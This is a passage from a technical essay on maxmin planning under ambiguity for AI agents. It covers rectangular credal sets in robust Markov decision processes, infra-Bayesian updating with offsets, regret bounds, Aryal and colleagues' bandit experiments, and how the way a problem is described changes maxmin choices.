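The worst-case value of black-or-yellow falls to 0 because the enlarged set includes an urn with 90 red balls. That urn takes its chance of "not yellow" from an urn with no yellow balls, and its chance of red given "not yellow" from an urn with no black ones. Before the announcement, the planner now intends to name red, and it still names red afterward. It has no reason to pay to avoid the news, since waiting and choosing early both guarantee 33.3.

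The planner has become consistent by reversing Ellsberg's preference for black-or-yellow and by forgetting that exactly a third of the balls are red.

What the planner gives up by using a rectangular set depends on which news it expects. If the announcement reveals whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, and this doesn't restrict the chance of black after "not red", which can be anything from 0 to 1. The planner can then make Ellsberg's choices and keep to them. Hill sees this as a principled reason to use rectangular sets when an analyst and a decision-maker have agreed on which news may arrive. The reason is weaker when a machine has many sensors and nobody knows which will report first.

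### When coins and memory help

Rectangular sets differ in how much they let the worst case vary, and one of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this matters. A machine repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the machine then returns to the doors. Its two models disagree about which door leads to the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a machine that knew the right door would earn 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74.

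| When an imaginary opponent picks the model | Highest guaranteed value | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for the whole run | **4.29** | Toss a coin on the first visit, then use the door shown to be right |
| On every visit, before the machine picks a door | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| On every visit, after the machine picks a door | 0 | Any policy |

The value of 0 comes from an (s,a)-rectangular set, in which the probabilities for each action vary separately. Both doors can then be wrong at once, although neither model has both wrong. The robust Bellman equation above assumes this kind of set. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising never raises the guarantee for such sets. In this example, both doors can be bad, so tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing either one.

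The value of 2.37 comes from an s-rectangular set, which Wiesemann and colleagues introduced in 2013. It still lets the probabilities vary separately from state to state, but within a state one choice of model covers every action. If one door is wrong, the other must be right, so a coin toss works as a hedge, much as Raiffa's coin did. The planner must then choose probabilities for its actions before taking the minimum:

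$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in C_s} \; \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$, and $C_s$ contains the plausible models of all the actions in state $s$ together.

Memory helps only if the machine can learn something that will still be true later. When one model holds for the whole run, the first visit shows which door is right, and the machine loses only half of the first reward on average. But if the model may change on every visit, earlier visits don't show which door is right now. Grand-Clément proves that a policy based on the current state alone is then good enough, for both kinds of rectangular set. A planner that uses the robust Bellman equation therefore doesn't use its experience during a task to decide between models. This is sensible against an opponent who adapts, but it wastes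 useful information when the world is merely unfamiliar.

Adding mixtures of models to the credal set, which seemed harmless for the delivery robot, can lower the guarantee here. A mixture is harmless if one coin toss decides which model holds for the whole run, but averaging the probabilities inside the models amounts to a new toss on every visit. Suppose the designers add a third model in which each door leads to the reward half the time. The machine can learn nothing useful under that model, and its guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37.

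### Why general sets are hard to plan with

A planner can instead keep the links between steps and take the worst case over complete models. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst-case value of just one fixed policy is then NP-hard, even when the set of models is convex. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

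The proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, turns a well-known puzzle into a planning problem. One-way roads join $n$ towns. A traveller who makes no choices starts in a home town and earns 1 for every step spent there. An opponent sets the probability that the traveller takes each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and the opponent must make those of the roads into each town add up to 1 as well. The traveller therefore returns home after at most $n$ steps on average.

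The opponent wants the traveller to be home as rarely as possible. The lowest conceivable total reward is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the opponent can achieve it only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. A method that always finds the worst case would therefore also determine whether any road map has such a round trip, which is an NP-hard problem. The condition on incoming roads makes the problem hard because it links the opponent's choices at different towns. Without it, the opponent could set the roads out of each town separately, and the robust Bellman equation would give the worst case.

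The result applies to the hardest cases, and many practical sets are easier. If the set is a short list of complete models, a planner can score a policy by evaluating it under each one. Finding the best policy is still difficult, because even with two models the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Grand-Clément proves that step-by-step planning works for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set of models is s-rectangular, or becomes s-rectangular once all mixtures of its transition probabilities are added. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the difficulty with other sets as the loss of the shrinking-error property that makes repeated updating work. Grand-Clément gives a more exact account, in which repeated updating still converges for any closed set but finds the value for the smallest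 s-rectangular set that contains the original, because it takes the minimum separately in each state. A designer who applied it to the wind problem would get 20 instead of 50, with no warning of the error.

### Looser sets

One attempt to reduce the caution lets several transitions depend on a few shared factors. The weather, for example, might affect every road a robot could take. Uncertainty sets of this kind are called r-rectangular, where r is the number of factors. Each factor varies independently of the others. Goh and coauthors used the idea to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

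Shared factors help less than one might expect. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that when each reward depends only on the current state and action, every policy based on the current state has the same worst-case value as it would if the probabilities for each state and action varied separately. The weather then matters only through the value of the state it leads to, so the same weather is worst for every road, and linking the roads does not raise the worst-case value.

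The link does matter when the reward depends on the next state, as in the wind plan, which earns a reward for a left wind at one step and a right wind at the other. But Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even with a single factor. When the reward does not depend on the next state, shared factors are easy to handle but do not reduce caution.

Another approach, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the probabilities can depart from a best estimate. Suppose the best estimate of $w$ is 0.5 and only one step may depart from it. The wind plan is then worth at least 25 + 10 = 35, compared with 20 when both steps may depart and 50 when neither may. The planner would still take the safe 40, but by a margin of 5 instead of 20.

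To plan step by step with a limit of $k$ departures, the planner includes the number already used in the state. This multiplies the number of states by $k+1$ and makes recursive calculation possible again. Grand-Clément points out that this method assumes the planner always knows how many departures have occurred. The assumption is awkward because a robot sees only which way the wind blew, and it cannot tell from a single left wind whether the chance of that wind was 0.5 or 0.8.

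### Which sets keep a plan consistent

A further theorem in Grand-Clément's notes nearly settles which of these planners are dynamically consistent. A closed, convex set of models is s-rectangular exactly when, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is best for all distributions over starting states.

A simplified version of an example in the notes shows what goes wrong otherwise. A machine will start in room A or room B with equal probability. What it earns in each room can depend on an unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1. In room A, its best action earns $1-p$ on average. In room B, it can do nothing and earn 0, or gamble and earn $2p-1$ on average.

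Before it knows its room, the machine does best by planning to toss a coin in room B and gamble on heads. This guarantees

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = 0.25,$$

whatever $p$ is, because room A does well when the gamble does badly. A plan to do nothing in room B guarantees 0. But once the machine finds itself in room B, room A no longer offsets the gamble. Tossing the coin may now lose 0.5 on average, so the machine prefers to do nothing. If $p$ could differ between the rooms, it would plan to do nothing there from the start.

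The theorem is limited evidence about consistency. It requires a policy to work for every possible choice of rewards, so a planner with a non-rectangular set may still be consistent on a particular task. For instance, the wind planner has no reason to switch if nobody offers it the 15. The theorem also compares starting distributions and does not cover a planner that revises its set of models as it observes the world.

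Designers who want to keep one shared $w$ can still score whole policies, as they could for the urn. In the wind problem this takes one line of arithmetic, but in a large task with a general credal set, computing each score may be NP-hard.

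## Infra-Bayesian agents: an update that keeps the original plan

A rectangular credal set keeps a planner consistent by adding models that nobody had found plausible. In infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the agent instead keeps its original set but records more after each observation, so that the plan it judged best at the start remains best. Kosoy and Appel designed the framework for agents that must learn about a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly.

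### Learning when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. If one hypothesis is exactly true and has a prior above zero, the learner's predictions about the policy it follows will eventually match what happens. This is not guaranteed if none of the hypotheses is true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the learner assigns a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next toss.

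If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, a tolerable approximation. But suppose the tosses go 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. It therefore considers the wrong side more likely for roughly the first third of every run, no matter how many tosses it has seen.

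An agent can rarely add the true hypothesis to its list, because it can only use hypotheses that it can compute, and the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents therefore have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. They assign this false belief a probability of 1.

A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that learning always requires computing the hypotheses. In the commenter's example, one hypothesis gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and another gives the size of the largest group with no connections among them. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but a fully connected network of $n$ points is enough to tell them apart, because the answers are $n$ and 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived,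 and that any list of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn from is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

Kosoy instead lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are all 0, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. A single distribution would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. If the agent can either bet on each bit, winning or losing 1, or pass, it bets on 0 for the even-numbered bits and passes on the rest. This guarantees an average gain of 0.5 per bit, even if no computer could predict the odd-numbered bits.

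The agent can still have a prior over such hypotheses. If hypothesis $i$ has the credal set $C_i$ and the weight $w_i$, the agent scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\sum_i w_i \,\min_{P \in C_i} EU_P(\pi).$$

It averages over the hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

### Bets against a predictor

Gelb uses a betting game to argue that Bayesian agents can lose money by assigning probabilities to what they don't know. The game has two yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which question to ask. The agent may then answer or decline. A right answer earns 1.1 and a wrong one costs 1.

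Bob, a Bayesian, thinks that any answer has an even chance of being right, so he values a bet at 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob will say, so it asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which has a probability of 1/4. His average result per round is

$$0.25 \times 1.1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

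Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has the same beliefs about the answers but leaves Omega's choice open. Whatever answers she plans to give, her credal set contains a distribution in which Omega chooses the question on which they do worst, so betting has a worst-case value of −0.475. Declining is worth 0, so she declines. This assumes that Omega can foresee her answers. If she could toss a coin that Omega could not predict after hearing the question, she would be right half the time under every distribution. Betting would then have an expected value of 0.05 under all of them, and she would accept.

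A Bayesian can decline too, but only if he believes that Omega's choice depends on his own future answers. If it doesn't, then whichever question comes up, either yes or no is right with a probability of at least 1/2, so one of the two bets is worth at least 0.05. Gelb regards that dependence as an odd causal structure, though it is accurate in this game.

Suppose Bob gives probability $q$ to an Omega that picks against him and otherwise expects an ordinary question. A bet is then worth $0.05 - 0.525q$, so he declines once $q$ exceeds 9.5%. If he starts with $q$ at 1% and loses 15 of the first 20 rounds, Bayes' rule raises $q$ to 12% and he stops betting.

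Infra-Bayesians answer that the agent may be unable to form a suitable prior. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because it would have to contain a perfect model of himself. Bob doesn't need a perfect model of Omega for these bets, since "Omega usually asks what I get wrong" is a simple hypothesis. The argument is stronger when an agent cannot list the ways a more capable system might exploit it, because Ingrid doesn't need such a list. But if her only hypothesis allows for exploitation, she will also decline to bet when a coin picks the question, and so give up 0.05 a round.

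### An update that remembers the other branches

In Ellsberg's urn with the announcement, prior-by-prior updating made the planner abandon its plan to name black. Kosoy and Appel's update keeps two pieces of information that prior-by-prior updating discards: the probability each distribution gave to the announcement, and what the plan would have earned if the announcement had been different.

The agent stores each distribution as a pair $(m, b)$. The first part, $m$, gives a weight to each outcome, and the weights may add up to less than 1. The second part, $b$, is a number called the offset, which starts at 0. The score of a plan under the pair is

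$$\sum_x m(x)\,u(x) + b.$$

Manish Aryal and colleagues use a version for finitely many outcomes in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. After each observation, the agent does the following for every pair:

- It removes the outcomes that the observation has ruled out, and leaves the remaining weights as they are.
- It multiplies each removed weight by the utility that the plan would have earned there, and adds the total to the offset.
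- It scores each remaining action under the new pair.

It then takes the lowest score for each action across the pairs, and chooses the action whose lowest score is highest.

In the urn example, a yellow ball automatically wins the 100, so when the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it removes the weight on yellow and adds 100 times that weight to the offset. The table shows the result for three of the possible urns.

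| Black balls | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset | Score for naming red | Score for naming black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Lowest score | | | | 33.3 | **66.7** |

Each plan's lowest score equals its value before the announcement, so the agent names black, as it intended. Under prior-by-prior updating, the urn with no black balls made naming black worthless. That urn now has an offset of 66.7 for its 60 yellow balls.

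If a yellow ball pays nothing, every offset stays at 0. Naming red then scores at least 33.3 and naming black may score 0, so the agent names red, as it originally planned. The update keeps both plans because the offsets record what a yellow ball would have paid.

The last step, renormalisation, subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another, so that earning nothing from now on scores 0 and earning the maximum scores 100. This never changes which action ranks first. In the first version of the urn, the scores already fit this scale. In the second, renormalisation triples them, to 100 for red and 0 for black.

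With the same update, the delivery robot keeps its plan to cross at the gate when the light is green, which prior-by-prior updating made it abandon. With offsets, crossing on green scores 28.4 under both models of what the colours mean, while staying scores 3.5 under one and 28.9 under the other, so the robot crosses. The model in which green is a bad sign gave green only a 1% chance, so only 1% of its weight is left to count against crossing. The designers don't need a likelihood threshold to get this result.

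Keeping track of the set can take little work in a small problem. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set, and the agent needs to store only the corners it started with. For the urn, these are the pairs for 0 and 60 black balls.

### What the update gives up

The agent stays dynamically consistent because its choices depend on branches that did not happen, which violates consequentialism. In the urn example, the colour it names depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. Siniscalchi would give up dynamic consistency first, so he has no reason to accept this update.

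Kosoy accepts the consequence even in a much starker case, counterfactual mugging, which she describes on AXRP. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. A policy of paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that considers only what can still happen refuses. An agent that keeps its original plan pays the $100.

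Kosoy defends this update by arguing that designers judge a learning algorithm by what it achieves from the start, so its later choices should follow the plan that was best at the start. This is a good argument for a machine whose designers bear the results of every branch, but a weaker one for someone who has already seen heads and cares only about what comes next.

The offset is a sum of utilities on branches that the agent has removed. If the operators later change the utilities, the stored offset is wrong, and the agent cannot correct it without a record of those branches.

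### What such an agent can learn

An agent that keeps its original plan still needs one that lets it learn. Kosoy (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes the outcome. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and in each round an adversary picks the outcome's distribution from the chosen arm's set. Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves a limit on its losses for hypotheses that resemble those of ordinary linear bandits, where an arm's average reward is a linear function of its features.

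Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. A model $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ for each action $a$. The world may choose any distribution from that set in each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is its largest expected shortfall from the guaranteed value:

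$$\max_{\text{worlds that fit } M}\left( T \cdot \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} E_P[r] \;-\; E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \right),$$

where $r$ is the reward in one round and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every model on the agent's list, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

No model has to describe the world fully. Several can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. In the bit example, "anything can happen" and "every even bit is 0" can both be true. The first guarantees nothing and the second guarantees 0.5 per bit, so the agent must learn to earn at least about 0.5 per bit.

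Appel and Kosoy determine which lists of models allow regret to grow as $T$ raised to a power below 1, though their upper and lower bounds do not match. They also improve on earlier results for two special cases. For a robust version of linear bandits, regret still grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, but in proportion to the dimension of the model class instead of its square. For robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, they improve the bound from about $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$ to about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, and the old one by a factor of 4.6.

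Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when the number of episodes $T$ exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 40 episodes, but with 100 states it is 400 million. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$. Their guarantee assumes that the same guaranteed value is available in every round, so it doesn't cover a robot that gets permanently stuck in the yard.

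These bounds are Kosoy's main reason for preferring the worst case. If the world fits one of the models, a maxmin learner can be assured of at least the value that the model guarantees, while an agent that assumed the best case would have no similar assurance. Measuring regret against the best single action in hindsight, the usual standard when an opponent controls the rewards, doesn't work well either. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which this regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

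Kosoy also argues that minimax regret is a special case of maxmin expected utility if a hypothesis may change the utilities. For each model, the adjustment subtracts the best achievable expected utility from the utility of every outcome. A plan's lowest expected utility across the models is then the negative of its largest regret. This shows that the worst-case form is flexible, but it gives a designer no reason to choose the original utilities over the adjusted ones.

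### A small working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems in which the agent's choice does not affect the situation it faces next. As a check, they gave it a single pair with the same prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two agents behaved identically in four bandit problems.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1. A predictor has put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box is worth $10\alpha$ and taking both is worth $11 - 10\alpha$, so one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested, but it knew the payoffs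 and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. They also note that an agent following evidential decision theory, which treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, takes one box too.

For an agent that must learn about a predictor, Kosoy proposes on AXRP that the credal set allow any prediction, but that the agent treat a false prediction as infinitely good. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. The method can fail when the agent has no way to observe that a prediction was false. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly leaves it empty, the agent never sees the box full, so it cannot prove the prediction false.

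In another test, a bandit had two arms that each gave a reward of 1 with a probability that could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per pull. Its expected reward can fall short of the better arm's by at most 0.3 per pull, whereas a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. Appel and Kosoy's measure of regret compares the agent only with the guaranteed 0.4, so the agent has no regret even when the first arm is always better.

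The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that paid more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm paid more often, but none over whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents. One was greedy and always took the action with the highest expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

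| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | **9.6** | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | **9.6** | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | **124.8** |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
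| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | **0%** | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | **0.4** | **4.8** |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, where each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so the infra-Bayesian agent was pulling the worse arm almost every time.

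The wrong prior also had to be extreme. The figures imply a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull of the trap, which lowers its average reward by 10. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm gives a reward more often would avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%, since 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3. A designer who was unsure about the trap and set the prior at 10% would have got a similarly cautious agent.

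In the trap experiment, the true world was always among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment does not test the problem that motivated the framework. None of the tests involved planning over several steps, where offsets would have to track the value of many abandoned branches. Aryal and colleagues leave large hypothesis classes and continuous states to later work, and report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

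## Redrawing the set: how the description of the problem changes the choice

An agent that keeps its original plan still depends on the credal set and utilities its designers started with. If two designers describe the same yard, road and depot differently, a maxmin planner may choose a different plan under each description. The choice can depend on which uncertainties the designers put in the set and which they assign odds, which models they admit, and which results they count in the utility.

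### Known odds inside unknown boxes

The Game of Drawers, which Nate Soares describes in *Knightian uncertainty*, shows what can go wrong when a planner represents one uncertainty with a set of plausible models but assigns probabilities to another. A player faces one of two boxes, does not know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1% chance of winning $99,300, otherwise lose $1,000 (average: $3) | Win $2 |
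| Box 2 | 1% chance of winning $99,500, otherwise lose $1,000 (average: $5) | Win $10 |

Suppose the box is ambiguous, the jackpot odds are known and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. Drawer A's lowest expected value is 3 and drawer B's is 2, so a maxmin planner opens A and has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Soares expects most people to open B. A planner that gave the boxes equal weight would also open B, since B averages 6 and A averages 4. An expected-utility planner would open A only if it were more than 5/6 sure of facing Box 1.

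Part of this complaint applies to expected utility too, because anyone who knew they faced Box 1 and valued every dollar equally would also open drawer A. Soares thinks caution about large losses belongs in the utilities. In another of his examples, he can take $100 for certain or a gamble that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on 1, in which case he must pay $898. He would refuse the gamble, although it is worth a tenth of a cent more on average. If the same figures were utilities, he would accept it, because a utility already includes how bad the loss would be for him. A maxmin planner can use such utilities too, and would then leave drawer A shut.

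The rest of the complaint is specific to maxmin expected utility. The planner ignores Box 2, where B is better by 5, and decides by Box 1, where A is better by 1. Whether it does so depends on how the designers divided up the uncertainty. For example, they might also treat the chance of the jackpot as ambiguous, between 0.9% and 1.1%.

| Which box | Chance of the jackpot | Score of A | Score of B |
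|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | Known: 1% | **3** | 2 |
| Even odds | Known: 1% | 4 | **6** |
| In the set | In the set | −97.3 | **2** |
| Even odds | In the set | −96.4 | **6** |

The planner opens A only if it is unsure about the box and almost certain of the jackpot's probability. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.999% would make A worth less than $2 in Box 1.

Soares calls the division between uncertainties that get probabilities and those that go into the set arbitrary. It isn't arbitrary for Ellsberg's urn, where the number of red balls is known but the number of black balls is not. But in a learned world model every probability is an estimate, so a designer who assigns probabilities to some uncertainties and puts others in the set needs a reason for treating them differently.

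### When everything goes into the set

Putting all the uncertainty into the set causes a different problem. Soares imagines a bettor who knows that one of two tennis players is much better than the other, but not which one. The match is over, and a trusted friend hands the bettor a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel, one of the players, won. Before working out whether the sentence is true, the bettor might say that the right probability for Anabel's victory is either 0 or 1. A maxmin planner with both values in its set would refuse to stake $1 to win $1 billion, even if it could choose which player to back, because either bet is certain to lose the dollar under one of the two values.

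A planner that can commit to a coin toss avoids this, since betting on a random player is worth about half a billion dollars whoever won. If the bookmaker takes bets only on Anabel, the coin doesn't help, and the planner's refusal depends on its set including a probability of 0 that she won. If her lowest probability were one in a million, the bet would be worth at least $999.

Defenders of the rule can reply that this set is a mistake. The values 0 and 1 are the probabilities the bettor will assign after working out whether the sentence is true, and the present evidence supports neither. By the same standard, since the ball has already been drawn from Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red would be 0 or 1, and all four of his bets would have a lowest value of 0. The reply is a good one, but it relies on an account of what the evidence supports, and the rule does not provide one.

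A still wider set gives every plan a catastrophic worst case. Soares points out that people usually take the worst case to mean losing the bet. A planner that considers everything possible would also have to include worlds where its observations of physics have been misleading and something far worse is about to happen whatever it does. If one model gives every plan a value of −1,000 and no other model gives any plan a lower value, all the plans tie. The planner then has no reason to prefer any plan, even one that does better than the others under every other model.

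### One extreme model, or one model twice

An extreme model can also decide the choice by itself. The delivery robot's shortcut is worth 22 under $M_1$ and −10 under $M_2$, the main road 9 and 2, and staying 4 under both. Suppose a designer adds a third model, $M_3$, in which a flood is likely to reach the depot. Every plan goes badly under $M_3$, but the robot loses slightly less if it is out. The shortcut is worth −95, the main road −98 and staying −100. The maxmin choice changes from staying to the shortcut. The designer meant to make the robot more cautious, but it now takes the plan that does worst under $M_2$, because that plan is 3 better than the next-best plan under $M_3$.

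A planner with a single prior could give $M_3$ a probability of 1% and divide the rest equally between the other two models. The shortcut would then score 4.99, the main road 4.47 and staying 2.96. The robot would take the shortcut even without $M_3$ in the set, and the flood has little effect on its reasons. An extreme model can still change the ranking under a single prior. If some other model made staying better than the shortcut by more than 198, a weight of 1% would be enough to rank staying above it.

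Maxmin expected utility has an advantage over equal weighting when a list contains the same model twice. Suppose the designers give every entry on their list equal weight, and $M_2$ appears under two names. The weight on $M_1$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the averages become 0.67 for the shortcut, 4.33 for the main road and 4 for staying, so the robot switches from the shortcut to the main road. If $M_2$ appears three times, the robot stays. The maxmin choice is to stay in every case, because repeating a model cannot change a plan's lowest value. This matters in practice because an ensemble trained on one dataset can easily contain several near-copies of the same model. A careful Bayesian would divide $M_2$'s weight among its copies, but would first have to recognise them as copies.

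Critics have long used this sensitivity against the rule of giving unknown possibilities equal weight. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that the objection counts against every plausible rule. His argument concerns states of the world, but it carries over if each model is a state and each expected utility an outcome. Take three plans, where the last two columns begin as one model that somebody has split in two:

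| Plan | First model | Second model, copy one | Second model, copy two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, A was worth 2 and 1, and B was worth 1 and 2. They are mirror images, so without any weights the planner should find them equally good. If splitting a model makes no difference, they remain equally good afterwards. B and C are also equally good, since swapping the first and last columns turns one into the other. A is then as good as C, even though C is never worse than A and is better in the middle column.

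Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy all five conditions this argument uses: duplicates make no difference, mirror images tie, adding an option doesn't change how two others compare, rankings are transitive, and a plan that is sometimes better and never worse ranks higher. Maxmin expected utility violates the last condition. It treats A and C as equally good because all three plans have a lowest value of 1.

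Designers might try to repair this by comparing the second-lowest values when the lowest ones tie. That rule ranks C above A, but it ranks B above A only after the split, so duplicates matter again. They might instead break ties only when one plan is never worse than another. C then beats A, but A ties with B and B with C, so the ranking is no longer transitive. The original maxmin rule is immune to duplicates, but it treats plans with the same worst result as equal, even when one is otherwise better.

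### Payments that no plan affects

The designers must also decide which results to count. Suppose the company has a second robot at another depot, and that robot earns 30 more if $M_2$ is right, whatever the first one does. The original table still applies if the designers count only the first robot's results, but if they count the whole fleet, they must add 30 to every plan's payoff under $M_2$.

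| Plan | Value under M1 | M2, first robot only | M2, whole fleet | Minimum, first robot only | Minimum, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 22 | −10 | 20 | −10 | **20** |
| Main road | 9 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 9 |
| Stay | 4 | 4 | 34 | **4** | 4 |

The maxmin choice moves from staying to the shortcut, although no plan affects the second robot. A designer could get any of the three plans by varying the extra amount. Below 2 the robot stays, between 2 and 19 it takes the main road, and above 19 it takes the shortcut. An expected-utility planner adds the same $30(1-w)$ to every score, so its choice doesn't change. The minimax-regret choice doesn't change either, because in each model every plan falls short of the best one by as much as before.

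The prior behind the maxmin plan also changes. With the original table, the least favourable priors give $M_1$ a probability of at most 0.29. With the extra 30 and randomised plans allowed, the maxmin plan takes the shortcut with probability 0.92 and the main road otherwise, which guarantees 20.96, and the least favourable prior gives $M_1$ a probability of exactly 0.48. Although the robot has learned nothing, an observer who inferred its beliefs from its choices would conclude that it had become more confident about the yard.

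Someone who dislikes ambiguity can defend the switch. The owner of both robots cares about their combined earnings, and the second robot's gain covers the first one's loss. The shortcut looked dangerous for one robot, but it is a good hedge for the company because the fleet then earns at least 20 under either model. This defence is reasonable for an owner who knows which earnings to count. It helps designers less if they must decide whether to include the company's other income, or anything else that happens to go well when $M_2$ is right.

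Redrawing the set cannot remove this sensitivity while still allowing Ellsberg's choices. In his urn, the prize for yellow is an added payment, like the payment of 30, and a rule that ignored such payments would have to rank black-or-yellow against red-or-yellow the same way it ranks black against red. The problem of added payments is therefore another form of the dispute over the sure-thing principle, and anyone who finds Ellsberg's choices reasonable has to accept some sensitivity to these payments.

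### Letting the data draw the set

Likelihood offers a less arbitrary way to decide what goes into the set. In the sets that Löhr and colleagues build from similar training examples, $\hat p_k$ is the weighted share of those examples with outcome $k$, and $e$ is their total weight. Each set contains every distribution $p$ with

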